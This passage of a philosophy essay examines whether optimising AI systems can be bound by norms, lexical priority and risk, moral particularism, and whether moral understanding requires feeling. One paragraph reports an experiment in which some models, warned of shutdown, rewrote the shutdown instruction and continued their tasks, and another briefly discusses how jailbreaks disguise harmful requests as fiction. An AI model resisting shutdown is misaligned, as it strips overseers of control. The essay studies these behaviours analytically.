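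The proof assumes that accuracy, $a$, can take any value on a continuous line. Suppose that some function $u$ gives every pair a number in the right order. For each $a$, $u(a, 1)$ is higher than $u(a, 0)$, so there is a gap between them. The gaps for different values of $a$ cannot overlap, because every pair with more accuracy must rank above every pair with less. Each gap contains a fraction, so each value of $a$ would need its own fraction. But there are more points on a line than there are fractions, so no such function exists.

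The proof depends on accuracy having a continuum of degrees. Many constraints have only two: the system either keeps its promise ($a = 1$) or breaks it ($a = 0$). In that case, a simple sum reproduces the lexical ordering exactly:

$u = M a + b$

Here $M$ is any number greater than the range of $b$, the difference between its highest and lowest possible values. An option that keeps the promise scores higher than one that breaks it, by at least $M$ minus that range, which is more than zero. If both options keep the promise, the one with the higher $b$ scores higher. The same method works for any finite set of outcomes, if $M$ is large enough for the smallest nonzero difference in $a$ to outweigh the largest difference in $b$.

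In Sarma's example, then, the system never gives up accuracy if satisfaction always adds less than 100. A developer can guarantee this by capping what satisfaction can add. Even a good that comes in unlimited amounts can have a capped total if each further unit adds less than the one before. The total might, for example, approach 50 without ever reaching it.

Sarma anticipates something like this and objects that a norm needs a separate state of prohibition, whereas even an infinite penalty is mathematically unstable and stays within the logic of maximisation. Infinite penalties do cause problems, and very large finite ones can too. With $M$ at ten billion, a common computer format that keeps about seven significant digits would round away small differences in satisfaction. But the system in her example needs only a weight of 100 and a ceiling. It is also easy to give a maximiser a separate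 state of prohibition. A chess program scores only legal moves, so it never weighs the benefit of moving a rook diagonally.

She would say the chess rules are a list that programmers imposed from outside, not a norm. That is fair, but the question then becomes whether a system can recognise a violation in a situation that nobody listed. That depends on its moral sensitivity and has little to do with scales.

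Weighted sums have a weakness, which *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes as a structural limit. Suppose one answer scores 10 for honesty and 0 for kindness, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. With any weights that add up to 1, at least one of the lopsided answers will score 5 or more and the balanced one will score 4, so no weighted sum picks the balanced answer. Weighted sums can therefore miss compromises, but they can easily express a strict priority for honesty. The same paper recommends lexicographic or constrained optimisation where some priorities are absolute, and both are still kinds of optimisation.

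Sarma also rejects lexicographic methods. She argues that a system must at some point stop improving the first objective and turn to the second, and that this point reveals the rate at which it trades one against the other. This is true of methods that stop when the first objective is good enough, but not of a strict lexical ordering, which uses the second objective only to break ties. A system that has kept its promise cannot improve any further on that objective. Benavoli and colleagues apply such an ordering to the shutdown problem, which is to design a useful AI agent that lets people switch it off. They show that the agent meets both demands if the instruction to shut down has lexical priority over its task.

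### Small chances of breaking a constraint

The trade-off returns when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that an answer would certainly gain the system in Sarma's example 10 units of satisfaction, but has a probability $p$ of being inaccurate, which would lose it 100. If the system maximises the expected total, it gives the answer whenever $10 > 100p$, that is, when the risk is below 10%. Raising the weight on inaccuracy lowers this threshold but never removes it. With a weight of a million, the system still accepts any risk below one in 100,000.

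Human absolutists, who think that some moral considerations outweigh any number of lesser ones, have the same difficulty. In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) imagines an official deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. She believes that no amount of passenger satisfaction could justify a pedestrian's death. Raising the limit carries a 0.1% risk of an outcome she values at −1000 for safety, which gives an expected value of −1. If she keeps the present limit, pedestrians may grow complacent, and there is a 45% risk of an outcome she values at −2, which gives an expected value of −0.9. If safety has strict lexical priority, this small difference requires her to keep the limit, however many passengers want it raised. Since almost any two options differ slightly in safety, passengers' wishes would hardly ever affect her decision.

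Lee-Stronach suggests that the official ignore sufficiently unlikely possibilities, and Smith (2024), in *How to model lexical priority*, also allows for risks too small to matter. But if the official ignores the risks on both sides, she will choose between the two options by passenger satisfaction, and may accept a slightly greater risk to life for a smoother ride.

Another solution looks even more like the capped reward. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) defends absolutism using orthodox expected utility theory, the standard theory of maximising under risk. Lee-Stronach's thesis gives an example in which saving a life is worth 10 and the total value of curing headaches approaches 10 without reaching it. Saving a life for certain is then better than curing any number of headaches. But a charity with a 1% chance of saving a life is worth only 0.1, so a donor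 should prefer one that is sure to cure headaches worth 5. As Lee-Stronach puts it, this kind of theory forbids trade-offs between the goods but allows them between prospects of those goods.

If an absolutist accepts this, an optimiser could follow her moral theory exactly. She might object that her constraint is about what she knowingly does, and that she would never tell a known lie. But the optimiser wouldn't either, since $p$ is 1 for a known lie. Both risk breaking the constraint only when they are unsure whether an act would break it.

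Lee-Stronach asks what the donor should do with a second $1,000. If the headaches already cured still count, curing more adds only about 0.001, so the money should now go to the charity that might save a life. If the count restarts, curing headaches is again the better choice. A reward that scores each conversation separately restarts the count every time. A model that accepts a one in 100,000 risk of breaking the constraint in each of a million conversations would break it about ten times on average. Few people make any one decision that often, so a tolerance for risk that is reasonable in a person may be too high for a widely used model.

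### Refusing and stopping

Sarma does not count a language model's refusing a request or ending its answer as stopping in the required sense, because a refusal is just another output that scored highest. If training has taught a model to refuse, she says, the refusal is a weighted part of the reward, and a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals) works by making compliance score higher. She makes similar replies about models trained on written principles and about internal representations of norms, since a model can represent a norm without enforcing it.

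Her explanation of jailbreaks is only one possibility. A nurse who reads out a patient's test results to a caller posing as the patient's daughter breaks confidentiality because she doesn't realise she is doing so, not because she has been offered enough to break it. A jailbreak that disguises a harmful request as fiction may work in the same way. To find out, researchers could leave the request undisguised and increase only what the model stands to gain by complying. If the model gives way as the gain grows, it is trading the norm for the gain, but if it gives way only to disguises, its weakness is in recognising violations.

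Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schlatter and others warned several models, partway through a series of tasks, that starting the next task would trigger a shutdown. Some models rewrote the shutdown instruction and carried on, while others allowed the shutdown. The resistance is worrying, but the variation is hard to explain if optimisation as such prevents a system from stopping. Sarma can say that the compliant models gave compliance a higher score, but then the claim that optimised systems cannot stop would not help predict whether a model will allow a shutdown.

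The requirement that the alarm not involve reasoning is doubtful in any case. Suppose a nurse works out from a patient's weight that the prescribed dose is ten times too high, and refuses to give it. She stopped because of arithmetic, yet she is clearly governed by a norm. A feeling of alarm does not avoid the problem of unreliable monitors either. Pilots flying through cloud can feel level while the plane is turning, so instructors teach them to trust the instruments instead.

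Developers can also add a filter, a separate program that blocks certain outputs. Sarma calls this management from outside, and says that needing a filter confirms that the model cannot govern itself. She says the same of GRACE, a proposed design that separates reasoning about norms from the pursuit of goals. Yet she does not conclude that people are managed from outside, although she attributes their self-control to mechanisms in the prefrontal cortex that override reward signals from elsewhere in the brain. She also accepts that some systems combine optimised parts with other parts, and that whether the added parts provide what she requires is an empirical question. Many AI products already combine a model with filters, so her proof may not cover them.

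### Whether anyone could observe the missing capacity

Sarma says that no outside observation can establish that a system has the capacity to be governed by norms, because even people can know only that they themselves have it. But she thinks observation can establish that a system lacks it. Her evidence that language models lack it is that they flatter users, give reasons that did not produce their conclusions, and invent facts.

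People do all these things too. Sarma says that a person who flatters her boss has the capacity and failed to use it, but that a model that flatters a user lacks the capacity. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so it cannot show this difference. Anyone who draws Sarma's conclusion must already believe that the model is an optimiser in the full sense and that such optimisers lack the capacity. Good behaviour would not count as evidence of the capacity either, since Sarma would attribute it to imitation.

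The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that it makes sense to treat a system as an agent if doing so helps predict its behaviour. Sarma replies that treating the chatbot as an agent failed in *Mata*, where the lawyers expected it not to invent cases. But that failure shows only that one chatbot was unreliable in 2023. If a later model hardly ever invented cases, Dennett's test would favour treating it as an agent.

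Part of her view can still be tested. She predicts that a model trained to stop inventing legal citations will still invent medical records or financial data. If a model learned caution in law and then showed it in medicine without any training there, that would count against her view. She also defines the missing capacity by what it does. A violation triggers it, expected reward does not, and it interrupts the process under way. Researchers could vary the violation and the reward separately and see which makes a system stop. That would not be conclusive proof, but people usually credit one another with principles on this sort of evidence.

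### What remains after a right decision

Some writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, argue that optimisation has a different limit. Even a justified act, they say, can leave something unresolved, such as a loss that somebody still has to answer for, and an objective cannot account for this. If a system causes harm while following its objective correctly, the harm can only become data for the next round of training. The people who approved the system's proposals, or those it harmed, are left with the unease.

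This idea of a moral remainder owes much to the philosopher Bernard Williams. His essay *Ethical Consistency* (1965) discusses cases in which a person ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. In the Greek story, Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail. Williams thought that even if Agamemnon believes he acted for the best, the duty he failed to fulfil remains, and it makes sense for him to regret what he did. Someone who gives up a mistaken belief has no such reason to regret its loss. Williams later described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. People would try to comfort the driver, but they would think less of him if he felt no worse about it than a bystander.

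A single number might miss this. Suppose that keeping an appointment with a friend is worth 20, and driving an injured stranger to hospital is worth 100. If the drive means missing the appointment, its total is 80. Another act that let nobody down could also total 80. The totals are enough to choose between acts, but they don't show that the drive left a friend waiting.

The best reply is that a system can record more than the total score, including which obligations it gave up and to whom they were owed. Its objective can also cover what it does afterwards, so that an apology scores highly after a missed appointment but not after a kept one. A system trained this way would explain itself, make amends and plan better next time, which is much of what a remainder calls for. Many language models retain nothing between conversations, which is an obstacle, but developers can add a memory, and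 some products already have one.

This reply leaves out the regret. Some philosophers think that regret after a right decision is only a useful habit that makes people careful about breaking promises. On their view, a system that makes amends lacks nothing of moral importance. Williams thought the feeling was part of seeing the situation correctly. If he was right, a system that apologised to the friend but felt nothing would still be missing something, whether or not anyone had optimised it.

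## Whether morality has a pattern that can be learned from cases

Sarma's argument is about the kind of machine that optimisation produces, but another doubt is about ethics itself. Training on examples prepares a system for new cases only if they resemble the old ones in some way the system can detect. If right acts have nothing in common except being right, a system could study a million of them and be no better prepared for the next one.

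### Rules and exceptions

John McDowell's article *Virtue and Reason* (1979) argues that what a good person knows does not fit into a set of rules. Philosophers call this uncodifiability. McDowell wrote that "however subtle and thoughtful one was in drawing up the code", cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong. Graff (2024) gives the example of a care robot whose elderly patient refuses his medicine. Whether the robot should tell his family depends partly on whether they are overbearing. A programmer could add a rule to tell only families who show appropriate concern, but would then need rules for recognising appropriate concern. People show it in many ways, including how often they visit and their tone of voice.

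Officials who follow rules too closely have the same problem. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, mostly because of innocent mistakes in their paperwork. According to Graff, several politicians and journalists concluded that this happened partly because officials relied on checklists and algorithms and had too little freedom to look at each case.

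According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, Aristotle held that moral generalisations are true only "for the most part" and that judgement depends on perception. Jonathan Dancy, a particularist, goes further and believes that a feature which counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another. *Jonathan Dancy's particularism* recounts two of his examples. Telling the truth is generally good, but it would be regrettable to willingly tell a Gestapo agent even the time of day. Returning something you borrowed is usually good, but not if the lender had stolen it. Particularists hold that moral thinking does not depend on having the right principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes principles, on this view, as "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need.

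Dancy's examples do not show that ethics has no pattern, because whether a feature counts for or against an act can itself follow a rule, such as "Return what you borrow, unless the lender stole it". Conversely, even if honesty always counted in favour of an act, there might be no formula for weighing it against kindness.

A stronger thesis, called shapelessness, would rule a pattern out. Tsu (2012) explains it in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* as the view that the acts a moral word correctly applies to have no non-moral property in common. Wrong acts include some killings, some lies and some broken promises, and on this view they share only their wrongness, not a non-moral property such as causing a loss of happiness. Someone given a list of wrong acts described without moral words would therefore be unable to tell how to continue it.

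### The argument from learning moral words

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, who all worked in Canberra, think that people could not learn moral words if shapelessness were true. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, begin with the way plain information changes moral judgements. Someone hears that a man broke a promise and thinks he did wrong. On learning that he had to break it to save a life, they decide that he was right. Then they learn that many more people died as a result, and they return to their first view. The argument, as Tsu presents it, goes roughly like this:

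1. People learn a word such as "wrong" from a finite number of cases.
2. They can then apply it correctly to cases they have never met.
3. The best explanation is that the cases have something in common, which people have picked up.
4. Moral words apply to acts because of what the acts are like in other respects, so this common element must be non-moral.
5. Wrong acts therefore have a non-moral pattern, although it may be enormously complex and nobody may be able to state it.

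The fourth step assumes, as people do when they argue, that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Someone who defends abortion and condemns infanticide, for example, has to point to a difference between the two beyond saying that one is wrong and the other is not.

The pattern could involve several features rather than one that every case shares. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that games have nothing in common to all of them, only overlapping similarities, like members of a family. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that if some games have feature A, others B and the rest C, then all of them have the property of being A or B or C. A list of features is more useful than a list of games because it also applies to games that nobody has invented yet, so joining the features with "or" is more than a trick.

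Tsu collects several answers on the particularists' behalf. Jay Garfield argues that people could learn a pattern only if it was short and clear, and nobody has produced one even for the word "game". The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one, which suggests they learn what typical birds are like rather than what all birds share. John Horty thinks people learn defaults. For example, if they hear that Tweety is a bird, they conclude that Tweety flies, but they drop that conclusion when they hear that Tweety is a penguin.

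Rosch's and Horty's accounts may well describe how people learn that promise-breaking is wrong, but neither implies that ethics is unlearnable. A program can measure how closely a case resembles typical ones, and it can apply a default until it finds an exception. Tsu also mentions jade, a single word for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A jeweller can still classify a stone she has never seen because each mineral has its own pattern.

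McDowell thinks that what unites the cases may lie in people's responses rather than in the acts. In Tsu's example, an old man puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents. Chinese onlookers see an act of filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common and still not know why anyone calls them pious. To apply the word to new cases, the foreigner would have to share the locals' interests, sense of humour and sense of what is outrageous. Wittgenstein called this kind of shared background a form of life.

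If McDowell is right, a learner who studies only the acts will fail. But one who also studies people's reactions to them may succeed, because those reactions come from finite brains and presumably have a pattern. Language models learn from text in which people describe what others did and praise, excuse or condemn it. So McDowell's answer supports the structural claim less than one might expect. He could fairly object that predicting what people call pious is not the same as seeing why it is pious. But he would then be questioning what the learner has grasped, while accepting that there was a pattern to learn.

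### Patterns that nobody can state

Neural networks matter here because they can learn a pattern that no one, including the people who train them, has written down. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, Dancy (1999) denied that learning moral concepts from instances requires the kind of similarity that only a generalist can accept, and suggested that networks could help explain how people learn this way. Paul Churchland's *Rules* argues that no living creature could search a huge stock of rules for the relevant ones and apply them in real time, so moral knowledge may be more like the skill of a pianist or a chess master.

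Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, tested whether moral classification can be learned from cases in 2006, using a small network and cases of killing and letting die. Each case named the person who acted, the act, the person who died, and a motive or a consequence. In one, Jill might kill Jack in self-defence, and in another she might let him die to make money. Guarini gave the network no moral rules. It received the parts of each case in order and classified the case as acceptable or unacceptable. Graff reports that Guarini trained it on the intuitions of 60 college students, and that it classified new cases with some accuracy.

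A network of this kind can easily make a feature change sides. Let $t$ be 1 if someone tells the truth and 0 if they stay silent, and let $w$ be 1 if the listener is a Gestapo agent and 0 otherwise. A plain weighted sum of $t$ and $w$ gives truth-telling the same effect whoever is listening. But a network can also contain an intermediate unit $h$, which combines the two:

$h = \max(0,\ t + w - 1)$

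$score = t - 2h$

With an ordinary listener, $h$ is 0, so telling the truth raises the score from 0 to 1. With the Gestapo agent, telling the truth makes $h$ equal to 1, so the score falls from 0 to −1. In a real network, training adjusts thousands or billions of such weights, and the result may be too complicated for anyone to put into words.

Guarini's network gives some support to both McDowell and his critics in Canberra. A trained network gets from non-moral descriptions to verdicts by a fixed, finite calculation. If the students' verdicts had followed no pattern, the network would have done no better on new cases than guessing, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith would expect. But nobody wrote the pattern down, so a learner can go beyond its examples without a code. Garfield's objection is also much weaker, since a network can learn a pattern even if it isn't short.

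Guarini came to doubt that networks support Dancy's particularism. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), he uses the idea of a surveyable standard, one that is limited in length and complexity. An example would be "killing counts against an act." Such standards do not settle a case alone, but he sees them as attempts to describe how cases resemble each other. So a network may not use principles when it runs, but people may still need them to explain why it treats two cases alike.

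Guarini's experiment did not test whether the network could pick out the facts that mattered, because he had already decided which facts each case would contain. MedEthEx had the same limit. The network's verdicts could only be as good as the students'. Its respectable score on new cases does not refute McDowell's claim that exceptions to rules will keep turning up. He never denied that rules work most of the time, and a short description of Jack, Jill and a motive leaves little room for exceptions.

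### Values that do not form a system

Even if ethics can be learned from cases, it may be harder to learn than other subjects. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in a 2024 interview that language models can overcome gaps and errors in their training text because all true things are connected and lies do not fit with them. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) finds this plausible for geography but not for ethics.

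He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A grid of nine squares contains a single x. If you know that the x is not in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row, you can work out that it is not in the right-hand column. Because the truths about the grid support one another, a learner can recover one that is missing. The learner can also catch a falsehood that conflicts with the others, as a detective does when witnesses have agreed on a false story.

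Queloz thinks that ethics lacks much of this support if Berlin's value pluralism is true, meaning that values conflict and have no common measure. If two of your beliefs about geography contradict each other, at least one is false. But if you believe that honesty is a reason to tell a friend his novel is bad, and that kindness is a reason not to, you need not give up either belief. A model that removed such conflicts would misrepresent the values it was supposed to learn. Queloz concludes that the more ethics is like this, the harder it will be for language models to go beyond their training data.

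Utilitarians and many Kantians would reject this pluralism. Even if it is true, it rules out only a general method for working out how every conflict should be resolved. Honesty can favour telling the friend while kindness opposes it, without contradiction. Each of these truths also supports others about similar cases. Nadia could reason from the secret trust fund to the hidden job loss because the same consideration applied to both. Some overall verdicts are connected as well. If a lie is justified because it spares someone a small hurt, the same lie would be justified if it spared them a large one, other things being equal.

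Queloz says only that progress will be harder, so good moral answers from present models do not refute him. To test his claim, researchers could leave some geographical facts and some moral judgements out of a model's training text and compare how well the model recovers each.

He also argues that the less systematic ethics is, the less people can leave their decisions to AI. Someone choosing between a career in philosophy and one in consulting can ask an adviser for all the relevant considerations, but still has to decide which matter most to her. This seems right, but it applies to any adviser. A wise friend could not make the choice for her either, and nobody would conclude that the friend does not understand ethics.

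### Learning from examples without a shared life

Graff accepts that neural networks may avoid the problem of writing rules, but he doubts them because of another of Wittgenstein's examples. A teacher shows a pupil how to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8. The pupil continues correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, convinced that he is going on in the same way. The examples he saw fit this continuation as well as the normal one. Few real pupils do this, because people share a biology and an upbringing that lead them to interpret examples in similar ways. Networks lack this shared background, and researchers have found that changes to a picture of a panda too small for people to notice can make an image classifier label it a gibbon.

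A care robot could make this mistake in ethics. Suppose it learns from examples to step in when a patient who must avoid gluten tries to buy bread. When gluten-free bread comes on the market, the robot stops him from buying that too, because it learned to respond to the look of bread and not to the reason for the rule. Graff thinks such failures are especially likely in moral life. Too much can matter in a situation, including years of shared memories, for a programmer to put it all into training examples, and society keeps changing in ways the examples do not cover.

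The argument assumes that the learner gets little more than a description and a label, such as "wrong". This describes Guarini's network fairly well, but not a language model, whose training text includes explanations of what gluten does and why some people avoid it. Graff also says that nobody can correct a network by asking it to imagine the situation from someone else's point of view. People can now ask a chatbot to do this, and it will usually revise its answer in response.

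Graff could reply that "I see your point" is a sign of understanding only from a being that shares our form of life, and that a model has merely learned when people write it. According to Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, some researchers credit the models' performance to human-like capacities and others to shallow pattern matching. But Graff's claim here is about evidence. He grants that a trained system could in principle do the right thing as often as good people do, or more often, but denies that anyone could reliably predict this in advance. His argument is therefore a reason to be careful about where people use such systems, particularly in situations without precedent, but it does not show that optimised systems cannot understand ethics.

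### Practical wisdom

Groff and Symons (2023), in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, claim that machine learning cannot produce full moral virtue. Aristotle distinguished good character, meaning reliable habits of feeling and reaction, from *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to see what to do in a particular situation. A nice teenager may have the first but not yet the second. Groff and Symons grant, for the sake of argument, that an AI could behave like a nice teenager, since habits are regular and training can capture regularities. But they argue that it could not acquire practical wisdom, which is by definition a power that nobody can break down into regular sequences of situation and response.

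In one of Groff and Symons's examples, a man has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day. He then gets the chance to see Primus, a band he has wanted to see live all his life, but he would have to stay away overnight. A teenager might insist that a promise is a promise, whereas many adults would forgive the man for going. Groff and Symons doubt that training could teach a machine to make this judgement. A system trained on one set of examples about respect and another about fairness would seem to need a third set showing when to apply each principle, and perhaps a fourth showing when to apply the third.

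This regress does not arise if the examples are whole cases that contain both considerations. The network can then learn how they interact, just as it learned to treat honesty differently when the listener was a Gestapo agent. Groff and Symons also point to Sparrow, a chatbot that Google DeepMind trained to follow a set of rules and that could not settle conflicts between them, but this is evidence about only one design from 2022.

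The more serious difficulty is the premise that practical wisdom is a power that cannot be reduced to any regular pattern. They admit that Kantians and utilitarians need not accept this. Even if it is true, wise people have brains, and brain cells seem to behave in fairly regular ways. If a person whose brain cells behave regularly can have such a power, we need a reason why a machine with regular parts could not. One could deny that the cells behave regularly, but then the argument would depend on a bold claim about neuroscience.

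If Lazar is right that current systems probably reason better about ethics than the median human, those systems very likely judge cases better than a nice teenager does. Groff and Symons could answer that even perfect judgements would not be practical wisdom unless they came from the right power. But then their thesis would no longer predict any particular mistakes, and no test of a system's answers could be evidence for or against it.

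### Moral learning as ordinary learning

The philosopher Peter Railton defends the opposite view in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020). He argues that people acquire moral competence much as they acquire other competences. Children gradually learn what hurts and helps people, what people want and whom to trust, rather than starting with a list of principles. They use the same general abilities to learn a language or to predict how objects move. He thinks an artificial system with learning abilities of this kind could become sensitive to the same features.

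Experiments with children lend some support to the idea that morality has a pattern that can be learned from cases. Judith Smetana and other psychologists have found that children of three or four already treat hitting differently from breaking a classroom rule. They tend to say that hitting is wrong even if there is no rule against it, but that where to put your toys depends on what the teacher has decided. Few parents explain this distinction. Children could have worked it out by seeing that somebody cries after being hit but not after toys are put in the wrong place, although they may also be born with some readiness to notice the distinction.

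Railton's best comparison is with language. Linguists have never written a complete grammar of English, and textbook rules have exceptions, yet children learn to speak and language models produce grammatical sentences. So children and machines can learn a skill from examples even if nobody has fully codified it. Anyone who argues that ethics can't be learned from cases because it can't be codified has to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to grammar.

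One possible explanation is that a community can't be wrong about its own grammar in the way it can be wrong about ethics. If everybody around you says "you are" to one person, that is correct English. But everybody around Huckleberry Finn thought that helping a slave escape was theft, so a learner who matched their verdicts perfectly would have learned the wrong lesson. Railton's view can answer this, because Huck had evidence besides his neighbours' verdicts. He had travelled with Jim and heard him grieve for his wife and children, so he could notice the harm whatever his neighbours called it.

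That answer works better for a child than for a language model. A child who hits someone sees the other child's face and may get hit back, whereas a model in pre-training reads about such things and predicts the next word. Its training text contains a great deal of testimony from people who suffered harm, including former slaves, so the model is not limited to the opinions of the majority. But it has to learn from reports what children learn partly by acting and being hurt. Railton's case therefore supports the implementation claim more firmly than it supports claims about existing systems.

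## Whether understanding right and wrong requires feeling

Some philosophers think that a language model could learn every pattern in ethics and still not understand it, because it has never been in pain or cared about anyone. They think it lacks phenomenal consciousness, which a creature has if there is something it is like to be that creature. Sentience, as used here, is the capacity to feel pleasure and pain.

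### Véliz's moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines creatures that behave just as people do but feel nothing. They give to charity, betray their friends and apologise, all without sympathy or guilt. Suppose you ask one of them to get off your foot because it hurts, and it moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to your reason, since it has never felt pain. She thinks algorithms resemble these zombies. A robot that carries a stranger's heavy shopping is following an instruction, in her view, because it has no idea what aching arms feel like. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

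1. To act for moral reasons, one must understand what it is to harm or benefit someone.
2. Nobody can understand this without having felt pain and pleasure.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. So algorithms do not understand harm or benefit, and cannot act for moral reasons.
5. Only beings that can act for moral reasons are morally responsible, so algorithms are not.

If the argument works, algorithms lack understanding, and therefore moral worth and responsibility. Véliz doesn't require experience of every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour by knowing what some pain is like. Feeling also motivates people. When they imagine injuring someone, they may flinch at the memory of being hurt, and Véliz, following Hume, thinks beliefs alone would not move them. A system that feels nothing would have only a list of values with numbers attached.

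Véliz admits that she cannot prove the third step, but says there is no more evidence that algorithms feel than that rocks do. Some of her other evidence is out of date. She wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, but Lazar recalls an exchange with Claude that looks like persuasion. He asked it to help him find people who had sought advice online about getting around unjust rules. Claude hesitated and explained its concerns, which his answers resolved. Véliz could say that his answers only set off a different learned response, but she would need her second step to explain why that isn't persuasion.

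A critic might say that a system that behaves like a moral agent in every respect is a moral agent. Véliz replies that people might never build such a system, because morality cannot be codified. But Guarini's network learned to classify cases without a set of moral rules. Véliz's more important reply is that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, the companies behind them will escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful about assigning responsibility, but it has no bearing on what a system understands. An employer can be liable for what its staff do even if the staff fully understand what they are doing.

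### Sparrow on who answers for a decision

*Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) begins with a man called Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car crash. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam asks an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well. Sparrow thinks Adam's behaviour is a caricature of moral reasoning, although there is nothing wrong with using an app to work out mortgage repayments.

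Sparrow explains the difference with an idea from the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, that ethics is personal in a way that arithmetic is not. Anybody could do the mortgage calculation in your place. Nobody could take Adam's decision in his place, and if it turns out badly, his remorse will be about what he did, whatever the app said. Advice is personal too. People listen to someone who has faced a similar choice because that person's life lends weight to the words, and the same words on a tea towel are banal. Sparrow's argument about machines can be put like this:

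1. A moral decision is always a decision for a particular person, who has to answer for it.
2. A being can make such a decision only if it makes sense to think that it could feel remorse.
3. This makes sense only of beings whose lives, faces and bodies allow others to tell real remorse from false.
4. Machines have no such lives, faces or bodies.
5. So machines cannot make moral decisions or give advice with moral authority.

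Sparrow's argument mainly denies that machines can have responsibility and authority. Sparrow also thinks that machines lack understanding, because they have no lives that could demonstrate it, but the argument supports that claim less. A historian can understand why a general's decision was wrong without feeling remorse, because the historian didn't make the decision.

Sparrow accepts that Adam would have made the same mistake by handing the decision to a wise friend, so the mistake doesn't show that the app understood less than the friend. Sparrow also allows that anyone can usefully explain a concept or suggest a new way to see a problem. Adam's father spent his career arguing for the greatest good of the greatest number, but in his own life he often put his family first. An adviser who asked Adam which of these his father would want the doctors to respect would have noticed something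 important, and the question would be just as good if the adviser had never had a father.

The third step is open to doubt because a person with complete facial paralysis can be sorry. Sparrow could answer that we know this because we know what human lives are like.

### The soldier who doesn't care

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) gave two arguments against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out the first, which is another argument from uncodifiability, and answers it by pointing to machine learning. The second argument does not depend on how the machine gets its standards:

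1. Anyone who decides to kill in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. Autonomous weapons cannot act for the right reasons.
3. So there is a moral objection to letting them decide whom to kill, even if they choose as well as soldiers do.

*The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) quotes an example from Purves, Jenkins and Strawser. A sociopath joins the army of a country defending itself against invasion. He attacks only combatants and uses no more force than the rules allow, but other people's suffering is never a reason for him to act. If it is troubling to send him to war, they argue, it should be just as troubling to send a machine.

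The soldier lacks moral worth. He might still be able to explain very well which attacks are lawful and why, so the example doesn't settle whether he understands. The objection also need not be decisive. Philosophical Disquisitions describes a hypothetical conscientious soldier who picks the wrong target 20% of the time and a machine that does so 5% of the time. Few people in the line of fire would prefer the soldier. Dombrovszki adds that self-driving cars may also have to make life-and-death decisions, so an argument meant only for weapons would count against those cars too.

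### Semler's reply

Semler supposes that engineers can give a robot any capacity except consciousness. She considers four capacities that a moral agent needs and argues that the robot could still be a moral agent, meaning that it could act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it did.

Action requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and Semler argues that these need not feel like anything. For example, Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but having this belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea can likewise want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling anything. One could object that Thea wants to write because she wants to share what she knows, and that she might not want that if nothing had ever pleased or disappointed her. Semler answers that if getting what you want causes pleasure, the pleasure is an effect and so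 cannot be part of the desire. On a popular account that goes back to Hume, a desire is whatever combines with a belief to produce action. This is awkward for Véliz, because Hume's claim that belief cannot produce action without desire does not imply that the desire must be felt.

The second capacity is having moral concepts, including concepts such as pain that moral reasoning uses. Like Michael Smith, Raffaele Rodogno uses the example of the blind person with a colour device. He thinks she cannot grasp why blue is calming, and that someone without moral emotions is in a similar position. Semler replies that the blind person can learn that blue calms people, and even how it affects the brain, and it would be odd to say she has no concept of red at all. People also have a third-personal concept of pain, which they use when they think about a stranger's toothache. A robot with only this concept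 would know that people in pain want it to stop, and how pain changes what they do. That seems enough for having the concept of pain to some degree, but Semler's claim that it is enough for morality is doubtful.

Semler's third capacity, responsiveness to moral reasons, has three parts. Suppose the shortest way home would lead Aleks to injure a bystander. He has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against that route, and be able to change his decision if the facts change. Véliz thinks that one must also feel the pull of the reason. Semler points out that people often make good decisions when they feel no pull, or feel equal pulls in both directions, and that fear or self-interest can pull them the wrong way. Semler's argument seems stronger here. An experimenter could test all three parts by changing the facts and seeing how the decisions change, without asking about feelings.

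The last capacity is moral understanding, and Hills does not mention feeling in any of the six abilities she associates with it. Sliwa thinks that emotional experience can help people grasp more fully what makes an act wrong, but her account allows for other ways to gain the same knowledge. Semler adds that people constantly understand things they have not felt. They can see why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although they cannot imagine what an octopus feels. Mel does not know what depression is like just because she has been sad, and a depressed person could reasonably object if she said she did.

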